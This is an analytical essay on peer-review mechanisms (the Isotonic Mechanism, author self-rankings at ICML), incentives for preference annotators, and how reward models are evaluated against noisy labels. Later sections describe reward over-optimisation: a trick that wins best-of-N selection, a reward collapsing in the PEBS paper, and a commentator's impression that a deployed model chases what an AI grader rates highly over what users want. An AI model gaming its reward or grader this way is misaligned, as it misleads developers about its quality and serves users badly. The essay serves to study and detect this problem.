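Authors usually know their papers better than reviewers do, but they have every reason to oversell them. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposes asking authors with several submissions only for an order, from best to worst, so that nobody can promote one paper without demoting another. The Isotonic Mechanism then moves the review scores as little as possible to fit that order. With the papers numbered in the author's order, it finds the adjusted scores $r_i$ that minimise

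$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-r_i)^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n.$$

Suppose three papers score 6, 7 and 4, and their author ranks them in that order, best first. The first two scores contradict the ranking, so the mechanism changes them as little as possible to make them consistent with it, by replacing both with their mean, 6.5. The third score is already lower, so it stays, and the result is 6.5, 6.5 and 4. If a new mean contradicts the next score, the mechanism averages that paper in too, and continues until all the scores fit the ranking.

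Averaging keeps the total at 17. A ranking that contradicts the scores brings them closer together. If the author had ranked the third paper best and the second worst, all three would have ended up at 5.67.

### When an honest ranking pays

Su proves that the true ranking gives the author the highest expected payoff under three assumptions:

- The author's payoff is a sum over papers of some function $U$ of the adjusted score, where $U$ never decreases and is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.
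- The author knows the true order of the papers.
- The review errors are exchangeable, so swapping them between papers wouldn't change their joint distribution.

The incentive to rank honestly depends heavily on a convex payoff. Suppose two papers deserve 8 and 5, reviewers make no errors, and the author's payoff from each paper is the square of its score. An honest ranking earns 64 + 25 = 89. The reverse ranking turns both scores into 6.5 and earns 84.5. But if the author only wants to get as many papers as possible above an acceptance threshold of 6, the reverse ranking is better because it gets both papers accepted instead of one.

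Su defends convexity by pointing out that very high scores bring talks and prominence. That argument is more convincing for prizes than for ordinary acceptance. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the rankings to choose best papers.

*Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (Yan, Su and Fan, 2025) extends the proof to errors whose size depends on a paper's quality. In its simulation of four papers, the true order gave the author a higher payoff than any of the other 23 orders. The next three best orders each swapped a single pair of neighbours, so a small mistake lowers the author's payoff only a little. Authors can also give a coarser ranking, such as naming their top third.

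Yan and colleagues show that, at least for some common error distributions, only questions about pairwise order keep authors honest. Asking how much better one paper is than another can reward a false answer. Suppose an author wants to maximize the sum of the squares of two papers' scores. The papers deserve 6 and 5, and the conference stretches the scores whenever the author claims a gap of at least 2. Falsely claiming that gap changes the scores to 6.5 and 4.5, which raises the sum of squares from 61 to 62.5.

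When papers have co-authors, running the mechanism for each author and averaging the results can reward lying, as Guo, Su and colleagues (2023) show in *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership*. They instead divide the papers into blocks whose papers all share a set of authors, and use only the rankings within each block. Honesty is then every author's best response if the others are honest too. This method ignores comparisons between blocks, but Guo and colleagues prove that no truthful method in the family they study can use them.

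### The ICML 2023 experiment

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) emailed a survey to the conference's authors just after the submission deadline and told them their answers wouldn't affect any decision. Of 18,535 authors, 30.4% completed the survey, and 1,342 ranked several of their own papers. The rankings covered 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

Nobody knows the papers' true quality, so the researchers tested the mechanism against other reviews. They picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared the result $\hat y$ with the average $y'$ of the paper's remaining scores. If reviewers err independently and without bias,

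$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y')^2\big]=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y)+\mathrm{Var}(y'),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error against the score that a very large number of reviewers would give. The extra term is the same for adjusted and unadjusted scores, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The measured error fell from 2.57 to 1.97 (23.5%) when the researchers averaged the results for co-authors, and to 2.02 (21.3%) when they used one author's ranking per paper.

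This is an improvement over a single random review. Conferences use the average of three or more, which leaves less error to remove. The choice of baseline also makes authors look more knowledgeable than they may be, because averaging noisy scores helps even when the ranking is worthless. Suppose a coin toss decides the order of an author's two papers. Half the time it contradicts the scores, and the mechanism averages them. If $v$ is the error variance of a score and $\tau^2$ the variance of quality among the author's papers, the squared error per paper falls on average by

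$$\frac{v-\tau^2}{4}.$$

The ICML figures imply that $v$ was about 1.7 for a single review. If quality varied as much relative to error as it did at ICLR that year, $\tau^2$ was about 0.54, and rankings decided by coin toss would have lowered the error by 0.29, compared with the measured reduction of 0.38 for authors with two submissions. Averaging three reviews lowers $v$ to 0.57 and nearly eliminates the coin-toss gain. Rerunning the analysis with shuffled rankings would show how much of the gain comes from what authors know.

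Authors' rankings of their own papers partly predict how those papers fare in review. ICML accepted 37.8% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26.1% of those they ranked lowest. Still, for 42.2% of authors, reviewers scored the lowest-ranked paper at least as high as the highest-ranked one.

### Citations as a second test

In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted the citations that 1,527 of these papers received over 16 months. The papers that authors ranked highest got about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. The table compares the authors' rankings with sorting each author's papers by their review scores after rebuttal.

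| Average citations | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, by the author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted papers, by review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers, by the author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected papers, by review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The study concludes that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, the evidence depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group contains it. Without it, the average gap between top- and bottom-ranked papers would be about 10 citations for self-rankings and 11 for review scores. The medians are also much closer than the averages, at 8 citations for authors' favourites and 6 for their lowest-ranked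 accepted papers. The advantage of self-rankings is more convincing for rejected papers, where no single paper dominates.

Authors may also have promoted their favourites. The researchers found the same pattern after excluding self-citations, and the two groups' preprints appeared at about the same time. They also argue that publicity at the conference couldn't have produced citations within two months. But more than half of the papers were online before authors saw their reviews, so authors had plenty of time to publicize them before the conference.

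### Fairness and gaming

The mechanism estimates scores more accurately for people with many papers. If the range of quality stays fixed, Su's bound on the total error grows only with the cube root of the number of papers, so it about doubles for an author with eight times as many papers. An author with one paper gets no adjustment, which is one reason Wang and Shi prefer rankings from reviewers.

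In their 2026 *Rejoinder* to critics, Su and colleagues respond that although only 24.3% of ICML 2023 authors had several submissions, 77.0% of papers had at least one such author. They also tested dividing long lists into topic blocks. For the two authors with 17 papers, the measured error was 2.16 with raw scores, 1.00 with the original mechanism and 1.35 with topic blocks. For authors with two papers, the figures were 2.55, 2.17 and 2.10. The blocks spread the gains more evenly and kept the overall improvement at about 21%.

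Critics worry more about gaming. A professor might rank a student's paper too high to help the student find a job, or rank a safe paper low to lift a borderline one over the threshold, as in the earlier example. Authors could submit filler papers just to rank them below their others. Conferences recur every year, so people can learn which tricks work. In the 2023 survey, 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted, but many others might not.

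ICML used the rankings in 2026. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that ranking was optional and that the conference compared the adjusted scores with the original ones. Area chairs saw roughly how large the difference was but not its direction, so they couldn't tell whether the authors thought more or less of a paper than the reviewers did. They could then reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer.

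This is a sensible way to limit the damage from false rankings. However, the conference averaged the results for co-authors. That version had produced the largest gain in the 2023 data, but it is also the one that can reward lying. The proof that authors will rank honestly also assumes that they care about adjusted scores, and here a ranking only brought a paper extra attention.

There is little evidence that large differences identify poor reviews. In a 2023 follow-up survey, the size of the adjustment correctly identified the paper whose outcome had most surprised its author 78.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for disagreement among reviewers. Some of that accuracy is to be expected, because the adjustment reflects the author's own opinion. In May 2026, Su and colleagues said that a randomised experiment was under way at that year's conference and that they expected to report findings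 later in the year.

### Order information for AI outputs

Annotators don't own the answers they judge, so the author's incentive has no direct counterpart in preference data. The closest case is a developer paying a writer to produce several model answers. A prize for the top-rated answer would suit the theory better than a fixed bonus for every answer above a cut-off, because the fixed bonus would tempt the writer to use strong answers to raise the scores of weak ones.

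The isotonic adjustment works with any order the developer trusts, even if it doesn't come from an owner. A developer can get such an order by planting a factual error in a copy of an answer, or by running two programs to see which one passes the tests. If annotators rate the damaged copy 70 and the intact answer 60, the isotonic adjustment gives both 65. For a Bradley-Terry model, the developer can add the known comparison to the training data.

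The order has to be right for the quality the developer wants to measure. For example, assuming that the more detailed answer is always better would distort accurate ratings from annotators who noticed the padding. This use is inferred from the mathematics, since all the trials above involved papers.

### Predicting what others will say

Honest, careful judges can still share a bias. Reviewers may favour a paper with a long proof without checking whether the proof needs to be long. In *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, Lu and Kong (2023) point out that ratings alone can't reveal this bias, because a high acceptance rate looks the same whether it comes from merit or from proof length. They therefore ask each reviewer to accept or reject the paper and to predict how likely another reviewer is to accept it.

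Let $v_1$ be the share who accept, $P_{11}$ the average prediction from reviewers who accept, and $P_{01}$ the average prediction from those who reject. With $P_{10}=1-P_{11}$, the predictions imply an expected acceptance rate $q_1$, and the paper's score $S$ is

$$q_1=\frac{P_{01}}{P_{01}+P_{10}},\qquad S=\frac{v_1-q_1}{\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)(P_{11}-P_{01})}}.$$

Suppose two of three reviewers accept a paper with a long proof. Those two predict an 80% chance that another reviewer accepts it, and the third predicts 60%. The expected acceptance rate is 0.6/0.8 = 75%, so the paper did worse than expected and scores −0.43. Only one of three reviewers accepts a second paper, which has a short proof. That reviewer predicts 40% and the other two predict 20%. The expected rate is 25%, so this paper did better than expected and scores +0.43. It therefore ranks above the first paper despite getting fewer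 votes.

The formula cancels both bias and carelessness under a simple model. Suppose each reviewer judges properly with probability $1-\lambda$ and otherwise follows the superficial cue. The cue shifts the actual and expected acceptance rates equally, so it disappears from the numerator, which is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. The expression under the square root is the covariance between two reviewers' votes, which is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^2$. The denominator is therefore also multiplied by $1-\lambda$, and the ratio doesn't change.

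In Lu and Kong's simulations with three and five reviewers, the method was at least as accurate as counting votes in every setting. It helped most when the cue favoured one paper and harmed the other. But the simulated reviewers calculated probabilities perfectly and knew exactly how the cue affected everyone. Real people who don't know they have a bias won't allow for it in their predictions. The method also assumes that all of a paper's reviewers are equally careless and equally strict.

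The method has another weakness that matters a lot for small panels. If every reviewer accepts a paper, there are no predictions from rejecting reviewers, and the method gives the paper an infinite score. It therefore can't correct for a superficial cue that leads all three reviewers to accept.

When labeling preference data, annotators could choose an answer and also predict what share of others would choose it. Someone who prefers a short answer but expects most people to pick the long one provides the information the method needs. However, if people expect the long answer to win because it really is better, the method will subtract that advantage too. Lu and Kong didn't test the method with people, and applying it to AI outputs is an inference from their theory.

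### Paying for honesty and effort

Developers can fairly easily pay for accurate predictions, because they can check them against what others chose. If an annotator predicts probability $p$ that another person will choose A, the developer can pay $1-(p-x)^2$ dollars, where $x$ is 1 if that person chooses A and 0 otherwise. An annotator who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn $0.79 by saying so, $0.75 by saying 50% and $0.70 by saying 100%. Payment rules that reward honest probabilities are called proper scoring rules.

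It is harder to pay annotators for reporting their preferences honestly, because nobody can check. A bonus for agreeing with another annotator encourages conformity. If 70% of people prefer long answers, someone who prefers short ones can raise their chance of a bonus from 30% to 70% by claiming to prefer long ones.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum asks people for their own answers and for predictions of how others will answer, then pays more for answers that turn out more common than predicted. Lu and Kong note that it guarantees honesty only with an infinite number of people, while a later method by Kong and colleagues needs only six but assumes that they all follow the same strategy. Most preference datasets have fewer than six people judging each pair.

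A developer could instead pay annotators based on how often they agree on the same pair minus how often they agree on different pairs. This removes the reward for always clicking the left-hand answer, since annotators who do this agree equally often in both cases. But suppose all annotators choose the longer answer, which appears on the left half the time. They agree on 100% of shared pairs and 50% of different ones, so they earn more than honest annotators who sometimes disagree.

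Conferences also try to motivate careful reviewing directly. For 2026, ICML offered free registration to the top quarter of reviewers and warned that it might reject all of a reviewer's own papers without review if they failed in their duties. These rewards depend on someone judging the reviews well, and the padded-review trial by Goldberg and colleagues suggests that people would often reward length.

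### Check questions

Developers can test effort more directly by mixing in pairs with known answers. If annotators must get at least eight of ten right, someone who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, and someone who is right on 90% of such pairs passes 93% of the time.

The bonus needed to make care worthwhile depends on how many pairs are checks. Let $s$ be the share of checks, $c$ the cost to the annotator of reading a pair carefully, and $p_h$ and $p_l$ the chances of being right with and without care. Careful reading pays if the bonus $F$ for each correct check satisfies

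$$F>\frac{c}{s\,(p_h-p_l)}.$$

If careful reading costs 20 cents of an annotator's time and raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and 5% of pairs are checks, the bonus for each correct check has to exceed $10. With 20% checks, it only has to exceed $2.50, but the developer then pays for many labels that add no new information for training the reward model.

Check questions work only if annotators can't recognise them or pass them with a shortcut. If the right answer is the longer one in 80% of the checks, an annotator who always picks the longer answer has a 68% chance of passing the eight-out-of-ten test. If the right answer is the longer one in only half of the checks, that chance falls to 5.5%.

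Questions used to check annotators' effort should also have factual answers. A developer who instead uses pairs on which most annotators agreed will fail people for having unusual tastes. Even good checks measure effort only on questions with clear answers, so they can't show whether someone gave an honest opinion about tone or about when a model should refuse.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

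Some annotators may work carefully and still lie because they want the model to behave in a certain way. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, limits how well any rule for combining their rankings can prevent this. If annotators may rank three or more answers in any order and any answer can win, then every deterministic rule can be manipulated by lying, unless one annotator always decides the outcome.

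Developers can avoid the theorem by narrowing the question. Suppose five annotators want a reward model to weight caution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and each prefers results closer to their own number. The mean is 3, but the annotator who wants 5 can raise it to 5 by reporting 15. The median would stay at 3, for the same reason as in the conference scoring rule of Noothigattu and colleagues.

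When annotators compare answers, a developer could use each person's labels to estimate how much weight they give to a quality such as caution, then take the median of those weights. Someone who always picks the more cautious answer would get a very large weight but would move the median no further than someone who moderately favors caution.

The median discourages lying, but with many annotators and normally distributed weights, it has about 57% more error variance than the mean. Estimating a weight for each person also takes many labels from everyone. The argument for the median covers only one attribute at a time. When people care about trade-offs between attributes, taking the median of each separately can make lying worthwhile again.

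Pooling labels limits one person's influence. If 1,000 annotators label equally often, each controls 0.1% of the data. But individuals can have much more influence on specialised topics. If only five people label the prompts about a certain medical question, each controls 20% of the labels on it, and two who coordinate control 40%. A developer can easily reduce this risk by assigning response pairs at random among qualified annotators and limiting how many labels on a topic come from any one person.

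## Testing a reward model against noisy labels

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with human labels held out of training. These labels are as noisy as the training data, so a score of 75% could come from a mediocre model or from one that already scores as high as the label noise allows.

### Why agreement between people isn't a ceiling

Suppose each annotator independently matches the population's preference on 80% of pairs. Two annotators agree when both match it or both miss it, which happens with probability

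$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68.$$

A perfect reward model, meaning one that always picks the answer most people prefer, agrees with a single annotator 80% of the time. If the test label is the majority vote of three annotators, the model agrees with it with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896.$$

The model agrees with annotators more often than the 68% rate at which they agree with each other, because a comparison between the model and a label contains only the label's random errors, while a comparison between two people contains both people's. A reward model that exceeds this rate may still be far from perfect.

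More generally, let each label be right with probability $p$ and let the model be right with probability $q$, with independent errors. The measured score $s$ and the model's real accuracy are then

$$s=qp+(1-q)(1-p),\qquad q=\frac{s+p-1}{2p-1}.$$

With $p=0.8$, a model that scores 68% is right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator, and a model that scores 74% is right 90% of the time.

Label noise also makes models harder to tell apart. A real difference of 5 points between two models shrinks to 3, so it takes about 2.8 times as many test pairs to detect. Majority votes of three reduce this to 1.6 times, but each pair then needs three labels, so the total is 4.8 times as many labels. Finding out which of two models is better therefore takes fewer labels if each pair is labeled once and more pairs are used. Repeat labels are still necessary to work out what score a perfect model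 would get.

### Uneven difficulty and shared bias

People could also agree 68% of the time because everyone agrees on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. A perfect model would then score only 68%, even against majority votes.

These two cases mark the ends of a range. For each pair, let $m$ be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular answer minus the share who prefer the other. A perfect model's expected score against single labels is $C=(1+\overline{m})/2$, and the rate at which two annotators agree is $a=(1+\overline{m^2})/2$, where the bars mean averages over pairs. Since $m$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than $m$, and the average of $m$ is never larger than the square root of the average of $m^2$. Therefore

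$$a\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

When annotators are drawn from one pool, the best possible reward model would match their labels at least as often as they agree with each other. For OpenAI's early labelers, who agreed 72.6% of the time, a perfect model would have scored between 73% and 84%.

A "perfect" model here is one that matches what most people choose, which is a problem if most people share a bias. Suppose that 80% of annotators choose the better answer on 90% of pairs, but on the other 10%, 80% choose the worse answer because it is longer. A model that always picks the better answer scores 74% against single labels, while a model that shares the annotators' bias scores 80%. Against majority votes of three, they score 82% and 90%, so collecting more labels per pair widens the biased model's lead.

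In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the ratings. The biology model predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. Conference reviewers agreed with each other on 61.0% of pairs of papers, and Bao and colleagues conclude that their models exceed reviewer agreement.

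That is correct, but it doesn't show that the models judge better than a scientist. If people agreed 61% of the time on the same pairs, a perfect model could score up to 73%. The two figures also come from different tasks, because the reviewers judged conference papers, not hypotheses.

### Experts choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models predict experts' preferences between AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each one. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference became the label.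 A limit of ten pairs per proposal left 92 pairs.

To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the label. The proposal labeled as preferred got the higher score 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. By the argument above, a model that always picked the proposal most experts prefer should match the labels at least 77% of the time, since the comparison scores also have random errors.

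The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The top score is also biased upward because it was picked as the highest of 19. If all 19 models had guessed at random, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the highest would have been close to 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing, but both scores come from the same 92 pairs.

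Some of the models' errors were systematic. The researchers and the models both had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often judged proposals by that anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score of 60%, it got about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

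The labels have limits too. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with the experts could also be right.

The benchmark comes close to the two-panel test of discussion, because two separate pairs of researchers discussed each proposal. Discussion and filtering by confidence together raised agreement with the other pair from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone didn't help: across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the rise could easily be luck, since there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

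A benchmark doesn't need preference labels when results are measurable. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The score depends on how much computing power a model needs to match the best human expert's result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments with feedback is a different skill from judging a written proposal, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other, and a model's failure to predict experts' preferences is weak evidence that it would do research badly.

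### Why the top of the range needs its own test

An ordinary accuracy score gives every test pair equal weight, but developers care most about the answers a reward model ranks highest. The papers that two committees reviewed separately at NeurIPS 2021 show how much less reliable judgments can be at the top. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how many of one committee's accepted papers the other would have rejected under four standards.

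| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | Expected from random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers plus rejections marked as close calls | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| As run | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Without posters marked as close calls | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The actual decisions were 35% better than chance under the two looser standards, but only 8% better for orals and spotlights, the papers chosen for talks.

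Most of this follows from the committees being selective. The two committees' final average scores correlated at 0.586. If the scores follow bell curves and each committee accepts its highest scorers, the other would reject about 40%, 49%, 56% and 75% of them at the four acceptance rates. Those figures are close to the real ones except in the last row. The committees made 54 choices between them in that row and agreed on three papers, while the calculation predicts about seven. With counts this small, the difference could partly be luck. Chairs also chose these papers for broad interest, which is probably more subjective than a review score.

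The underlying effect is regression to the mean. A very high score usually reflects both high quality and lucky errors, and the luck doesn't carry over to a new set of judges. If $\mu$ is the average score and $R$ the reliability, the expected quality of an item with score $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid y]=\mu+R\,(y-\mu).$$

If one NeurIPS committee scored a paper 2 points above the mean, the other committee would, on average, score it only about 1.2 points above the mean.

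### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-$N$ selection, a developer generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so the result depends entirely on the top of the reward range. Suppose the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The reliability is then 0.5, so on average only half of the selected answer's reward advantage reflects higher quality.

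In practice, the errors may be less regular. The last column of the table adds a flaw in which one answer in a hundred contains a trick that gives it a higher reward than any ordinary answer, although its quality is −1.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's reward above average | Winner's real quality | Real quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
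| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.00 |

With ordinary noise, picking the highest-reward candidate from a larger set still improves quality, although the reward overstates that candidate's quality by a growing amount. With the flaw, quality rises at first and then collapses, because a larger set is more likely to contain a candidate that uses the trick. Searching harder for high reward then makes the real result worse, which is called over-optimisation.

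A test on random pairs would hardly detect the flaw, because the reward model orders 75.0% of such pairs correctly without the flaw and 73.8% with it. To find it, a developer has to check the answers with the highest rewards. People who had no part in the original labels can rate the highest-reward answer out of 4, 16 and 100 without seeing the rewards. If their ratings fall while the reward keeps rising, the reward model is choosing from too many answers.

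Further training can find such tricks more efficiently, because once a trick earns a high reward, the language model learns to produce it more often. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the usual penalty measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Best-of-$N$ selection moves it by about

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.8 for the best of 16.

*PEBS* provides a recent example of a reward failing under optimisation. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on PRISM prompts against one of the Skywork reward models, using both the original reward and a calibrated version. The original reward collapsed when the KL divergence reached 1.0, but the calibrated one didn't. If the divergence was measured over whole answers, the model had moved only about as far as best-of-six selection would have taken it. The paper reports a gap of 2.16 in judged reward between the two versions. Pairwise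 accuracy and best-of-$N$ tests couldn't have predicted this difference, because calibration doesn't change their results.

More generally, pairwise accuracy may be a poor guide to training results. *PEBS* cites a study of personalised preferences (Rezk et al., 2025) in which the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the language model trained on it was only 0.08 to 0.31.

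In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model already in use, is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even where that isn't what the user wants. Over-optimisation would look like this to a user, but an impression can't establish the cause.

### Models trained on review scores

Noisy labels and optimisation come together when researchers train AI reviewers on the outcomes of peer review. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a language model to review papers and rate them. Part of its reward depends on how close its rating $\hat s$ is to the human reviewers' average $s$:

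$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This encourages a model to give every paper a middling rating. If the human averages follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a model that rates every paper at the overall average gets 71% of the maximum reward. A model that predicts half of the variance gets 82%, so reading the papers adds only 11 percentage points.

When Zeng and colleagues began reinforcement learning without first training the model on example reviews, its ratings clustered around 6. They fixed this by training on example reviews first and by using fewer papers with average scores between 5 and 6. The second fix has a drawback because of regression to the mean. Extreme averages are partly due to luck, so a larger share of the model's training targets exaggerate how good or bad a paper is.

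Rewarding accurate ratings alone also led to generic reviews, so Zeng and colleagues added a reward from an AI judge that compares each review with a reference. They report large improvements in quality, but they measured quality with another AI judge. If both judges give longer reviews higher scores, the model could raise its score by writing more. Human ratings could settle this only if the raters allowed for length, since people also overrate padded reviews.

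In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced reviewers' opinions with citations. The target score is a paper's citation count divided by 5, capped at 10. The model loses reward in proportion to how far its score is from the target, and earns a bonus for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. They trained the model on accepted papers and tested it on 2,365 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere.

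The main result is a rank correlation of 0.776 between the model's ratings and citations, compared with 0.492 for human ratings. This covers only the 1,000 most-cited papers in the test set, which an editor couldn't have identified in advance. On the whole test set, the model's correlation was 0.612. On 218 papers that first became public after June 2024, it was 0.651, compared with 0.392 for human ratings. The model seems to predict citations better than reviewers do, though reviewers weren't trying to predict them.

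Its ratings also stay close to the middle. The 100 most-cited papers averaged 214 citations and got an average rating of 6.48, against a target of about 10. The last 100 of the top 1,000 averaged 6.1 citations and got 5.37, against a target of about 1.2. The order of the ratings is informative, but they greatly understate the differences between papers.

Citations are also a biased measure of quality. The reward doesn't adjust for a paper's field or age, even though a 2018 paper had about seven years to reach 50 citations and a 2025 paper had less than one. Rasool and colleagues accept that the reward may partly reflect popularity, and they offer the score only as an optional flag for editors.

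Using such a score to change papers is riskier than using it to predict citations. In *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI models searched for review criteria that predict citations, then rewrote papers to score better on them. With one model, the average score of borderline papers rose by 3.33 points on a ten-point scale, although the rewriting didn't change the experiments. Some of this was real improvement, because most human readers preferred the new version for 287 of 364 papers. But clear writing may predict citations partly because strong research groups write well, and polishing a weak paper doesn't make its results stronger. Zhao and colleagues warn that any measure is likely to be gamed once it becomes a target. To test whether the higher scores lead to more citations, they would have to publish some papers in the original version and some in the revised one.

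### AI judges that agree and are wrong

AI judges can be much more consistent than people. Zhao and colleagues had four AI models compare papers in pairs, accepted the top quarter of each ranking, and measured how often two rankings led to different decisions. Two rankings from the same model, or from two models in the same family, disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS did. Some pairs of models from different families disagreed more often than random decisions would have. The models were early reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones might agree more.

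The study takes consistency as evidence of a reliable signal, but two runs of one model can agree because they share its mistakes. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and an AI judge adds a bias with variance 2 that is the same in every run, plus a random error with variance 0.2. Two runs correlate at 0.94, but each correlates with quality at only 0.56, and averaging more runs can't raise that above 0.58. Two human reviewers with independent errors of variance 3 correlate at 0.25, but the average of three such reviewers correlates with quality at 0.71. Real reviewers share some biases too, so their advantage would be smaller in practice.

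Bao and colleagues found such shared tendencies when they compared AI judges with scientists. The AI judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Two judges that rate almost everything 6 or 7 will rarely differ by more than a point, even if neither can tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated AI-generated hypotheses as far more novel than the papers' own (6.67 against 4.36). If a developer used such a judge to reward new hypotheses, training would favour whatever features lead an AI model to rate text as novel.

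### What benchmarks do with disputed pairs

RewardBench, for years the standard test of reward models, treats one answer in each pair as correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% didn't reliably improve results elsewhere. The table compares an older reward model with a smaller one from the Skywork paper.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
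|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| PPE Preference | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4% | 75.1% |
| JudgeBench | 70.2% | 73.4% |

The older model scores higher on RewardBench but lower on the other benchmarks. The Skywork model's performance doesn't transfer to every task either. On Bao and colleagues' pairs of hypotheses, it scored 53% for feasibility, 55% for probability and 49% for novelty.

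PPE Preference uses real people's choices, so label noise limits the scores. If each choice matched the population's preference 80% of the time, the two models' real accuracies would be about 74% and 84%. With noisier labels, a model that scored 70.6% could be almost perfect. Collecting repeat labels on a sample of the pairs would show which noise level is closer to the truth.

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can find the best of several answers, which resembles how developers use reward models. It also has a category for ties, where several answers are equally correct and a good reward model has to score them close together and above the wrong ones. The benchmark doesn't cover answers people disagree about, because it fixes in advance which answers are right.

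*Diverging Preferences* proposes detecting divisive items and removing them from benchmarks. That makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure a quality people agree on. But it has the same drawback as discarding disputed training pairs, because we would learn little from the remaining score about how a reward model handles refusals or the amount of detail.

A developer who keeps the disputed pairs can test whether the reward model predicts how annotators split. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A model that gives A a 60% chance of being preferred and one that gives it a 99% chance have the same accuracy on this pair, but their Bradley-Terry losses, averaged over the annotators' labels, are 0.67 and 1.85.

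Current reward models may do badly on such a test. *Diverging Preferences* tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading open model at the time. The model's predicted probability that its higher-scored answer would be preferred averaged 84% when annotators agreed on a winner, and still averaged 76% when most annotators had called the pair a tie.
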